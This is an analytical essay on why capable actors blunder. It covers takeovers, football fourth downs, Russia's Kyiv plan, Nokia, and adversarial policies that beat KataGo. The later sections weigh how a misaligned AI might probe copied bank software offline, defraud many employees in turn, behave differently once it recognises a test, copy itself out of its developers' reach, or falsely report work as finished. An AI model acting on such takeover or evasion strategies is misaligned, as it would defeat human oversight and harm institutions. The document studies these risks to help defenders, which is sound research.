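When a listed company announces that it is buying another, the immediate change in its share price roughly reflects what investors think the purchase will do for the buyer. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003), in *Do Shareholders of Acquiring Firms Gain from Acquisitions?*, used these price changes to assess 12,023 acquisitions by American listed companies between 1980 and 2001. For each acquisition, they compared the change in the buyer's share price over three days with the change expected from movements in the wider market. They classed a buyer as small if its market value fell within the range of the smallest quarter of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

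The average buyer's shares rose by 1.1 percent, but buyers' shareholders as a group lost $218 billion on deals worth roughly $3 trillion. Shareholders of small buyers gained $8 billion, while those of large buyers lost $226 billion. The total was negative because a small percentage fall in the value of a giant company outweighs many small gains. *Firm size and the gains from acquisitions* (2004), the published version, puts the average loss at $25.2 million per deal, which implies a larger total of about $303 billion.

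Neither total measures how often buyers blundered. The median buyer's shares rose by 0.36 percent, so investors welcomed more than half of the deals. About 95 percent of the losses came after 1993, most of them in a single merger boom. Moeller and colleagues also point out that a share price can fall for reasons other than a bad purchase, for instance because the deal reveals that the buyer has run out of ways to grow on its own. The gap between large and small buyers is harder to explain away. An acquisition by a small firm earned 2.24 percentage points more than a comparable one by a large firm, regardless of how the buyer paid or what kind of business it bought. Greater resources evidently didn't make companies better at choosing acquisitions.

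### Fourth downs

A better test would have a known right answer, skilled decision-makers and strong competition, and American football comes close. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and if it fails on the fourth, the opponent takes over where the play ended. Most teams therefore used to kick on fourth down, either far downfield or for a three-point field goal. The alternative is to "go for it" and use the fourth attempt to try to keep the ball or score a touchdown.

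In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005), the economist David Romer used the first quarters of 732 professional football games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons to work out which choice was better at each point on the field. He valued each situation by the points a team could expect to gain on its opponent from then on, and estimated all the values together because each depends on the situations that tend to follow it.

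The easiest case to check is a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain to bring three points. A touchdown attempt succeeds about three times in seven and brings seven, so both choices yield about three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, whereas after any score the opponent receives a kickoff and starts from a much better position. Romer valued the touchdown attempt at about 3.7 points and the kick at 2.4, and estimated that choosing the attempt raises the chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams in his sample kicked all nine times they faced this choice.

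Over the whole field, going for it was better on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 (90 percent) of them. On the other 1,604, where kicking was better, they went for it only nine times. They made the inferior choice on 36 percent of all fourth downs, almost always by being too cautious. Coaches know things that averages leave out, such as how well their players are doing that day, but if this explained the kicks, the rare attempts should have gone much better than average, and they didn't. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes near-universal agreement that coaches were too conservative. It also includes a caveat from the statistician Michael Lopez that older data may have exaggerated the problem by rounding the distance to go, so that an inch and a yard could look the same.

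Teams made these mistakes often, but each bad kick lost them only about a third of a point. Romer estimated that a team that stopped making them would win about one extra game every three seasons.

The coaches may also have had different goals from their employers. The writer Michael Lewis, quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield*, called going for it excellent strategy but "a risky career move", since a coach who fails in an unusual way gets the blame. Sandholtz, Wu, Puterman and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that coaches choose optimally and ask what attitude to risk would explain their choices. They find a cautious attitude, which became less cautious between 2014 and 2022. But almost any behaviour looks optimal if the analyst can choose the goal afterwards. For an opposing team, it makes little difference whether the coach is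 confused or protecting his job, because either way he kicks when he shouldn't.

Romer's paper was online by 2002, according to an article by Lewis for ESPN, but coaches took another fifteen years or so to change much. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* dates the shift to 2017, when aggressive play helped Philadelphia win a championship. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. The season is now one game longer, so the rise per game is about 73 percent. Some of the change may reflect better odds, since teams now succeed more often on short attempts. Still, a plan that relied on teams being as cautious as they were in 2000 would have been badly out of date by 2025.

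### Russia's plan for Kyiv

Unlike football coaches, who can try again the next week, Russia's leaders had one chance when they tried to take Kyiv in February 2022. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They relied heavily on Ukrainian military data, and Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general, so their account of Russian thinking comes largely from the Ukrainian side.

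Russia planned to complete its invasion of Ukraine in ten days and to be ready to annex the country by August. The plan assumed that a fast advance on Kyiv would bring down the government and that most Ukrainians would then stay passive. Russia succeeded in misleading Ukraine's commanders into expecting the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, and its troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one. But the planners kept the plan so secret that units received their orders only hours before crossing the border, and many were unprepared for a real fight.

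The need for surprise may have justified that secrecy, but the lack of a fallback is harder to defend. The RUSI researchers found no sign that anyone had asked what to do if a key assumption turned out to be wrong.

A public survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in December 2021 found that one Ukrainian in three would resist a Russian intervention with arms. Surveys for the FSB, Russia's security service, had found that Ukrainians distrusted their politicians, and the planners seem to have concluded that Ukrainians wouldn't fight. In a second RUSI report, *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023), Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds describe the Russian services' failure to report honestly on how well their own efforts were working as a critical weakness. Expecting a quick victory was a common and perhaps forgivable mistake,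 since American officials also warned that Kyiv might fall within days, but having no plan for a slow war was a blunder.

Ukraine dispersed its aircraft, air defences and ammunition before Russia's first missiles landed in 2022. When Russian airborne troops seized Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, Ukrainian fire kept reinforcements from flying in. The Russian columns had to come by road, where the massed guns of two artillery brigades did much to stop them. Ukraine gained time to mobilise with each week, while the Russians had no alternative plan, and by early April they had left the area around Kyiv. Ukraine didn't need to predict Russia's errors to benefit from them, since dispersal and artillery would have helped against a better plan too. Russia was still strong enough to shift its forces to Donbas and gain ground there over the summer.

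### Nokia and the smartphone

Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. By 2013 its share had fallen to around 3 percent, and it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Nokia lost its lead even though its phone division spent nearly €3 billion on research and development in 2010, roughly twice what Apple spent on all its products.

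*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on interviews with 76 managers, engineers and outside experts to explain what went wrong at Nokia. Many described a company run on fear. Top managers feared Apple and the stock market, and pressed their subordinates to deliver new phones quickly. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, so they played down problems and promised more than their teams could do. The main problem was Nokia's operating system, Symbian, which suited older phones and was hard to adapt to touchscreens. Top managers who heard that the work was going well kept putting money into the next phone at the expense of a better operating system.

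Other scholars put more weight on structure. In *Ringtone* (2017), Doz and Wilson trace much of Nokia's trouble to a 2004 reorganisation that made units compete for shared resources and made it harder to agree on a strategy. Lamberg and colleagues, in *The Curse of Agility* (2021), argue that the company's efforts to stay nimble contributed to its decline.

All these accounts come from people who already knew that Nokia had lost its position, and former managers have reason to blame fear or their bosses. BlackBerry, Palm and Motorola also lost their positions in the same years, which suggests that even a well-run Nokia might have struggled. But the interviews show that engineers and middle managers knew about Symbian's faults while those faults still mattered to the company's decisions. Nokia's leaders did not know, but they could readily have found out by making it safe for employees to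 tell them.

### How capable organisations go wrong

In both cases people lower down had information that never reached the top in a usable form. An officer or engineer who reports bad news may suffer for it immediately, while the harm from silence comes later and falls on everyone. The problem is worse in a tall hierarchy. If a warning has to go through five managers, and each passes it on undiluted four times out of five, it reaches the top intact only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

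Success makes leaders less inclined to look for such warnings. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 within weeks and almost without fighting. Arreguín-Toft argues that all sides tend to start wars with inflated hopes, but that much stronger sides are especially prone to this because their overwhelming power leads them to expect a quick win. Overconfidence is also a popular explanation for why large companies lose money in takeovers, although economists dispute it. In some samples, large buyers do better than small ones when the target is a listed company, and there is no obvious reason why overconfident managers would choose well only in those deals.

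An organisation can also choose badly even when each of its members chooses sensibly. Nokia's units had good reasons to fight for their own products, just as a coach has good reason to fear failing in an unusual way. The person deciding faces different rewards and penalties from the team or company, so more skill or effort from that person won't necessarily help.

A failing choice is harder to reverse once money and lives have been lost to it. These sunk costs can't be recovered, so they shouldn't influence the decision, but a leader who stops has to admit that the losses achieved nothing. Arreguín-Toft describes how a war that drags on forces a strong state's leaders to choose between escalating and looking incompetent. Nokia bought out its partners in Symbian in 2008 and kept using the operating system until 2011. Such persistence can look reasonable for a long time, and Nokia still sold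 about 100 million smartphones in 2010.

Such errors last only where an actor has enough spare money or strength to absorb the damage. Romer quotes the economist Milton Friedman's argument that firms which don't come close to maximising their returns are unlikely to stay in business for long. That argument stops working in football, where luck and injuries easily hide a mistake that deprives a team of one win every three seasons, so owners don't fire coaches for it. A large company can likewise survive a bad takeover that would ruin a small one. Competition therefore limits how much an actor can err and survive, but the limit is looser for those with more to spare.

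### Which failures count as errors

Case studies usually start from a failure that somebody wants to explain, and few books cover takeovers that went roughly as planned. Counting every war in a period avoids this problem but leaves out disputes in which the weaker side gave in without fighting. Arreguín-Toft's 200 wars include 57 losses for the stronger side. If the weaker side had given in without a war in another 200 disputes, the stronger side would have failed in 57 cases out of 400, or 14 percent.

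Many of the 57 may also have little to do with bad choices. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they care less about them. Only the weaker side is fighting for survival, so the stronger side's public or elite eventually forces a withdrawal. By this account, the United States lost in Vietnam because it had less at stake than North Vietnam did. Leaving a war that isn't worth continuing can be a good decision, even if entering it was a bad one. Such a withdrawal is also poor evidence of how the same state would fight for its own survival.

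Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often behave as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. Britain fought two tiny South African republics because it thought the security of India, and so of its empire, depended on the sea route around the Cape. He adds that a lack of interest can't explain why strong states have lost increasingly often. These are good objections to treating Mack's theory as a complete explanation. But Arreguín-Toft also thinks long wars are often lost because the stronger side gives up, so his own account allows weak resolve a large role.

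His figures allow a rough estimate of how many defeats came from choosing the wrong strategy. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the table from his book, which covers 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach and 22 in which they used opposite ones. The stronger side lost about 35 of the first group (23 percent) and 14 of the second. If it had lost 23 percent of the second group too, that would have been about five defeats. A mismatch in approach might explain the other nine, which are less than a fifth of all 49 defeats and about 5 percent of the 173 wars. Even these nine may not all be blunders, since an army that has sensibly trained for one kind of war can't quickly switch to another.

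The estimate leaves out other errors, such as starting a war that wasn't worth fighting. So a much stronger state may have lost as few as 5 percent of these wars through its own error, or as many as 28.5 percent if every loss counts. Neither figure includes blunders in wars the stronger side won anyway, which may well be more common.

The fourth-down record is more reliable because Romer counted every decision, not just the memorable ones, judged each by the average results of similar plays rather than its own outcome, and studied teams that badly wanted to win. It is good evidence that highly paid experts under intense competition can get the same choice wrong nine times out of ten for years. But each of those errors lost the team a third of a point, and nobody has a comparable count for decisions on which a state or a company staked its survival.

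## Being stronger and being hard to exploit are different things

Football coaches could kick too often on fourth down for years because each bad kick lost their team only about a third of a point. A stronger side loses its position through an error only if the opponent finds the error, can act on it in time, and gains more from it than the stronger side can lose and still win.

Suppose a company is €100 million ahead of a rival and makes a mistake that would let the rival gain €30 million. The company stays ahead even if the rival notices at once. A mistake that would let the rival gain €120 million could end the company's lead, but if rivals notice half of such mistakes and can act in time on half of those, the company still has a three in four chance of keeping its lead. In 2022, Russia lost the ground around Kyiv because it had not planned for a slow war, but it still had enough troops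 to attack in Donbas.

Some errors help the opponent even if the opponent doesn't notice them, as when a football team benefits from the other side's bad kick. But an unlocked door does a shop no harm until a burglar tries it, and the damage from errors like that depends a lot on how hard the opponent looks for them.

### Two ways to measure a player

A chess rating or a league table measures strength, or how well a player does against the opponents it faces. Exploitability is how much a player can lose to an opponent who searches for its weaknesses. In a zero-sum game, it is the gap between the value of the game and what the player gets against a best response.

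In the earlier example of one guard and two sites, the guard who always stands at A has an exploitability of 4 − 20/7, or about 1.14, and the maximin guard's is zero. But the guard at A does better against an attacker who usually goes for the bigger prize, so ranking the two guards by their results against that attacker would put the more exploitable one first.

Real programs of about equal strength can also differ in how easy they are to exploit. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, studied a card game in which players build decks and hide their hands. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses each move without looking ahead. Rubin built a program that looks ahead by repeatedly guessing the hidden cards and comparing possible turns. One version won 50.5 percent of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies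 of both programs. The attacker won about 90 percent of its games against ByteRL but 62 percent against the program that looks ahead. The head-to-head games and the attacks used somewhat different settings, but that probably doesn't explain the 28-point gap.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

The clearest case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Its users measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

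Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, which could not learn from the games, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary's network was random at first, and it learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary itself would. It could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

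A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

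So they trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger and fails to defend the ring, and the adversary captures the whole ring at once. KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when playing with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best humans. Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

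The adversary beats KataGo, but it is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so no single ranking by strength can describe all four.

The ring meets all three conditions for a serious error. It was hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. KataGo also detected the danger too late to respond, often only one move before the capture, and its network typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The gain was also large. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five games that the adversary won against KataGo at a million visits per move, by margins of between 97.5 and 189.5 points.

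One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08 percent of practice games started from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against one later version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others.

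The researchers first retrained the old adversary against a version of KataGo that had studied the known attacks. The adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent, with 8 percent as much computing as the defence had used. It still captured rings, though of a slightly different kind. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't take one back because of a rule against repeating positions. It won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits.

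The second defence was an arms race in which an attacker trained to beat KataGo and KataGo then trained against the attacker, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat nearly every attacker it had seen. But a newly trained attacker, which used less than 5 percent of that version's training compute, won 81 percent of its games against it at 512 visits, again by capturing rings. The rings differed in size, position and contents. Humans hardly notice such differences, but KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

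The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small patches, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. A retrained attacker still won 78 percent of games against the program when the program had twice as many visits. They still suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself rarely encounters strategies it would never choose.

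Giving KataGo more time to search makes the attacks less effective, but the benefit varies a great deal:

| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| | | 1 million | 82% |
| | | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
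| KataGo after nine rounds | New, with little training | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The drop from 81 to 4 percent shows that the arms race largely worked against an attacker with little training compute. But the final attacker of the nine rounds, with about a quarter of the defender's training compute, still won 42 percent of games at 16 times as much search. More search also takes time. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a good home computer, and KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at that setting. Even a 4 percent win rate matters if the attacker can keep trying, because it gives an even chance of winning at least once in 17 games.

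Since 2024, KataGo has gained transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the strongest of them makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The new networks may be harder to trick, although the 2024 experiments showed that a transformer alone doesn't remove the flaw. Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on them. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a download page with entries as late as September 2025, says that neural networks in Go are weak at very large groups and races to capture. That problem is broader than ring-shaped groups, but it suggests that KataGo's developers don't consider its judgement of large groups solved.

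### Games with a head start

A handicap measures how much stronger one player is than another. If an engine starts without a piece and still wins, its advantage was larger than the piece. In chess, a knight has been too much for at least one strong engine to give up. The *‘AI chess’ directory*, a reading list, includes a 2020 report that David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight.

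In July 2026, the Go program KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap in a three-game match. Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. Such estimates presumably assume that both sides will play like an engine from then on. But the site also cites a Korean newspaper's view that KataGo had dominated human professionals in earlier games with the same handicap.

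Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points, so KataGo recovered 7 points of the head start. The newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that two stones were worth about 17 points in the second game and that Shin won it by 4.5, so KataGo recovered about 12.5. KataGo outplayed Shin in both games but still lost. The time limits also helped Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Three games are too few to measure the gap in strength precisely, but they suggest that it is close to two stones under these conditions.

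Shin won by choosing an opening that settled a large part of the board early, avoiding fights and protecting his lead, not by finding a blind spot. 羊城晚报 explains that strong players do this because they assume an AI that starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended has already worked out the reply. This is the inference from the Deep Blue example, and against KataGo it is usually right. But a player who reasons this way would also leave an endangered ring alone, so KataGo's real mistakes would go unpunished. The Go expert who gave KataGo nine stones could win because he knew of one particular situation in which KataGo's confidence was no evidence that it was right.

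### Engines against perfect play

Chess offers a more direct way to find an engine's errors. For positions with up to seven pieces, databases called endgame tablebases record the result of perfect play, so anyone can check whether a move turned a win into a draw or a loss. Go has no equivalent for the full board, which allows around 10¹⁷² positions, but exact answers exist for some small problems. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) uses a collection of endgame puzzles that a separate program can solve perfectly to test how KataGo's play depends on its network and how much it searches.

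Other evidence shows that KataGo is some way from perfect. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares its analysis of small-board openings with that of the 2024 edition. Most of the lines previously rated as draws are still rated as draws, but the evaluations of some others changed a great deal. The Adversarial policies in Go site also has positions from games against the cyclic attacker where KataGo failed to find the correct move even after a billion visits.

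An error rate measured on ordinary positions is a poor guide to exploitability, because an attacker helps choose which positions arise. Suppose an engine makes a losing mistake in one position out of 10,000. If it plays perhaps 125 moves in a normal game, it has about a 1 percent chance of making such a mistake. Against an attacker who knows how to reach one of those positions, it may lose nearly every time. The engine would still score almost perfectly on a tablebase test, which would accurately reflect its average play but not its exploitability.

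### Copies and free tries

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. One captured group can swing a game by a hundred points, while a state or a company can spread out its assets so that no single mistake loses most of them. Tseng and colleagues, however, expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in messier settings, because Go has simple rules, few possible moves and an opponent in every game. Both arguments are reasonable, and the experiments don't settle the disagreement because they show that a far stronger player can have a fatal weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are outside Go.

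The attackers also had unusual advantages. They could run a copy of their opponent, the copy never changed, and a lost game wasted only computing time. Whether the result carries over to a conflict between humans and AI depends largely on which side has these advantages.

The developers of an AI system have most of these advantages, at least at first. They can put the same model in the same invented situation thousands of times, change one detail and try again. They can also inspect its internal numbers, which the Go attackers could not. If a misaligned AI has a weakness like the ring, its developers are best placed to find it before the AI can do serious damage.

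This advantage has limits. KataGo could not recognise a test, but an AI that can may not make the same mistakes in tests and in real use. A frozen KataGo lost to the same trick hundreds of times, while a system that remembers its defeats might lose to it only once. If the AI belongs to a rival, or has copied itself out of its developers' reach, defenders may have only a similar model to practise on. In Go, the original cyclic attacker won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, a superhuman program it had never played, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Human players who understood the trick did better, beating both programs and several others. Developers who find a weakness in one model therefore have good reason to work out why it exists, since an explanation may help against a different model when a memorised attack would not.

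An AI attacking human institutions would start with much less than KataGo's attackers had. It can't copy a finance ministry and run the copy ten thousand times. Its failed attempts may leave traces, and people can change their procedures after a single attempt. People also generalise better than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues note that a player who understands the cyclic attack can easily teach a novice to defend against it, while KataGo needed a great many examples and still lost to new variants.

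Some parts of an institution are easy to copy, though. An AI could install the same software that a bank uses and look for flaws offline, where nobody would see it fail. It could also try the same deception on many people separately. Suppose that a fraudulent request fools one employee in 200. If the AI can try 500 employees and the failures have no consequences, it has a 92 percent chance of fooling at least one. Now suppose that one employee in 20 reports the request, and that the first report alerts everyone. The AI's chance of success before that report is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.05), or about 9 percent, even though each employee is as easy to fool as before.

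## Which causes of human blunders advanced AI would share

KataGo lost its ring-shaped groups of stones because of a blind spot that came from the way it learned, not because of fatigue or fear of a boss. A more capable AI might likewise lack most of the failings that make people blunder, but share some and have a few of its own. Whether a planner can count on its mistakes depends on which failings it has.

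### Fatigue, fear and careers

Fatigue should not cause blunders in advanced AI, because an AI doesn't need sleep. It may still do worse late in a long task for other reasons, such as the amount of text it has to keep track of.

Fear and ambition do most of their damage inside organisations, as they did at Nokia. Copies of one AI that share a goal have no reason to hide bad news from each other. The warning that had to get past five managers arrived intact only about a third of the time, but it would arrive intact about 95 percent of the time if it went through five copies that each passed it on 99 times out of 100.

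An AI organisation might not consist of copies, though, because a group of specialised AIs might beat a single general one, just as a relay team of a runner, a cyclist and a swimmer will beat the best triathlete. If those AIs came from different companies and had different goals, some office politics could return.

Training can also produce something like a career incentive. If developers reward an AI for work that looks finished, it learns to report that the work is finished, whether or not it is. If they reward confident answers, it will sound overconfident even without vanity. But developers can test for these habits and change what they reward, which is probably easier than changing the culture of a large company.

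### The limits of forecasting

More intelligence doesn't help much when the necessary information is missing. Nobody can work out a password from a chat log that contains no clues to it. Even a brilliant physicist could not derive general relativity from a few webcam pictures of a falling apple, because they don't show that all masses attract each other. Other problems require too much computation to solve exactly. The memory needed for an exact solution to the equations of quantum mechanics grows so fast with the number of particles that chemists use approximations, then check them by experiment.

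Chaos also limits forecasts, because tiny differences now become large ones later. Barak and Edelman build their case on this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Over a few days, a sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one. Further ahead, both get worse until neither does better than a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, so they think an AI would have a much bigger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an edge over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

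Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

The scores are weak evidence because boards and voters choose leaders for many reasons, and the differences between people may be tiny compared with the difference between people and a future AI. The same table is also consistent with ability helping, since the heads of the largest companies outscored the heads of the smallest, who were only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

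A more serious objection is that a good strategist doesn't have to see far ahead. It can keep its options open and make a new plan when things change, and small advantages over short periods add up. Suppose a struggle consists of 101 separate contests, and luck matters so much that the better side has only a 55 percent chance of winning each one. It still has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of them.

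Barak and Edelman, however, expect people to have their own AI tools for short tasks. If those tools are as good as the opponent's, the 55 percent falls to 50 and the advantage disappears. The argument then depends on whether people can trust their tools and how far those tools lag behind the opponent's. Chaos alone doesn't protect anyone, because it also makes the defenders' forecasts less accurate.

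### Learning without failing

Some sceptics expect AI to keep making mistakes because most skills take practice, and practice involves failure. AI companies lack the data to train AI in most skills, and often nobody has collected it. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples, as with secretly running a worldwide conspiracy.

Games are a misleading guide to how AI would perform in the real world. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which, as Barak and Edelman point out, nobody can do in the real world. Long tasks are also hard to learn from final results alone. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a 50-step attempt succeeds about once in 200 tries, so the learner rarely sees a success to learn from. Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best in months, while self-driving cars took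 far longer than their makers expected, partly because so many rare events happen on the road.

But an AI that knows its limits may be able to work around them. A robot that has never done a backflip can choose a plan that doesn't need one, or persuade someone to let it practise. Persuading people, managing projects and finding security flaws are part of ordinary work, so an AI could practise much of a hostile plan without doing anything suspicious.

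An AI might also practise in a simulation. A simulated material may contain a million identical molecules, but the AI has to learn the properties of only one, so it needs relatively little data. Simulation should work much less well for a government or a market, because people differ and change their behaviour when they realise someone is predicting it.

As sceptics argue, AI systems will probably keep making mistakes, because they will move on to harder tasks as they master today's. But this may not help us. A grandmaster makes mistakes against other grandmasters and still beats every beginner. An AI would be prone to mistakes against human institutions if overcoming them were near the limit of its ability, but a patient AI could wait until the task was well within its ability.

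Advanced AI will also keep making errors because its opponents adapt. Better advertising makes customers more sceptical, and a brilliant AI prosecutor may face a brilliant AI defence lawyer. The problem is worst between AIs, since fully simulating a more capable system would more or less require building it. People adapt too, but institutions often take months or years, and a fast AI could do a lot in that time.

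### Imperfect but unpredictable

Those who expect AI to become less fallible can point out that developers train away mistakes that customers notice, copies can check each other's work, and an agent that knows about a weakness can correct for it. If these ways of removing errors worked well enough, they would produce what Yudkowsky calls an efficient agent.

Arbital calls an agent epistemically efficient if you can't predict its errors, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as any you can think of. Both depend on the subject and on who is judging the agent. An ordinary player should treat a chess engine as efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to study the position might not.

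The standard example is the stock market, where the prices of large companies are often wrong and sometimes crash, but nobody can reliably predict 10 percent movements a month ahead. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement makes the same comparison in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, using an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked one of its games. It advises readers to assume that, with a much smarter AI, "what flaws you see yourself, it may also see".

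An efficient agent can still often be wrong. Suppose an AI breaks into a building and has to leave before the guards respond to the alarm. If it always expects them ten minutes later than they come, defenders who know this can rely on catching it. If its estimate is equally likely to be ten minutes too early or ten minutes too late, the guards will catch it about half the time, but knowing about the errors won't help them catch it more often. And if the AI knows how uncertain its estimate is, it can leave earlier. Its mistakes still hurt it, just as bad kicks hurt football teams, but defenders can't plan around a mistake whose direction they can't predict.

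A commenter on Arbital's essay argues that any superintelligence must be efficient. The commenter assumes that the AI corrects every bias it knows about and predicts its own remaining errors better than humans can. If people could predict one of its errors, the AI could too, and would already have corrected it. The argument is valid, but the second assumption contains most of the conclusion. Being better at a subject doesn't guarantee being better at finding one's own mistakes in it. KataGo was far better than people at Go overall, yet a human expert could predict its trouble with rings when KataGo couldn't.

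### Bugs that nobody has looked for

Every complicated program has bugs and every person has mental flaws, so it seems reasonable to expect both in the first general AI systems. Training and testing remove the flaws that affect an AI's usual work but may leave others, just as the chess champion Bobby Fischer kept believing in conspiracies because it didn't stop him winning at chess. Customers will complain if an AI accountant can't add, but probably not if it misunderstands how coups succeed. On this view, early general AI will be very buggy outside the work it was built for, especially at something as far from that work as taking over the world.

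This argument is stronger for early or specialised systems than for later ones with broad training. Developers want AI systems to plan, persuade, write software and find security holes, and these are many of the skills a takeover would require. Developers also keep improving their products, so a bug that ruins one system's plans may be gone from the next version, perhaps because the failure made people notice it. Even the later systems may have trouble combining their skills in a situation that nobody could test.

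Others compare AI with large companies, which can do things no individual can, seek power, and have goals that differ from the public's. If those features were enough for an AI to take over the world, companies should have done so already. Companies cause serious problems, but so far people have been able to manage them. Someone might reply that companies are made up of humans and are too disorganised to take over. If so, the argument about AI takeover applies only to systems without those limits.

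Arbital replies that economic theory does not imply that companies choose the best available strategy. If they did, a government could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine by writing a good enough contract. Most companies don't use internal betting markets to improve their forecasts. Their employees want different things, and can refuse orders or talk to journalists. A group of identical AIs might have none of these problems, so the record of corporate blunders is poor evidence about how often such a group would blunder.

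But companies are restrained by competitors, customers and courts as well as by their own incompetence. An AI that needed money, legal rights or people's trust would face similar limits, however good its decisions were. The comparison with companies is more convincing as an argument that an AI's power would be limited than as an argument that it would make mistakes.

### One flaw in every copy

Different people make different mistakes, so when one guard falls asleep, another can still notice the burglar. Copies of an AI have the same strengths and weaknesses, so having them check each other may be less effective than it seems.

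Suppose each copy of an AI misses 10 percent of the mistakes it checks, independently of the other copies. Three copies checking the same work would together miss only one mistake in a thousand. Now suppose that 5 percent of all mistakes come from a flaw every copy shares, so no copy recognises them, and that each copy still independently misses 10 percent of the rest. One copy would then miss about 14.5 percent of all mistakes, three would miss about 5.1 percent, and a thousand would still miss 5 percent.

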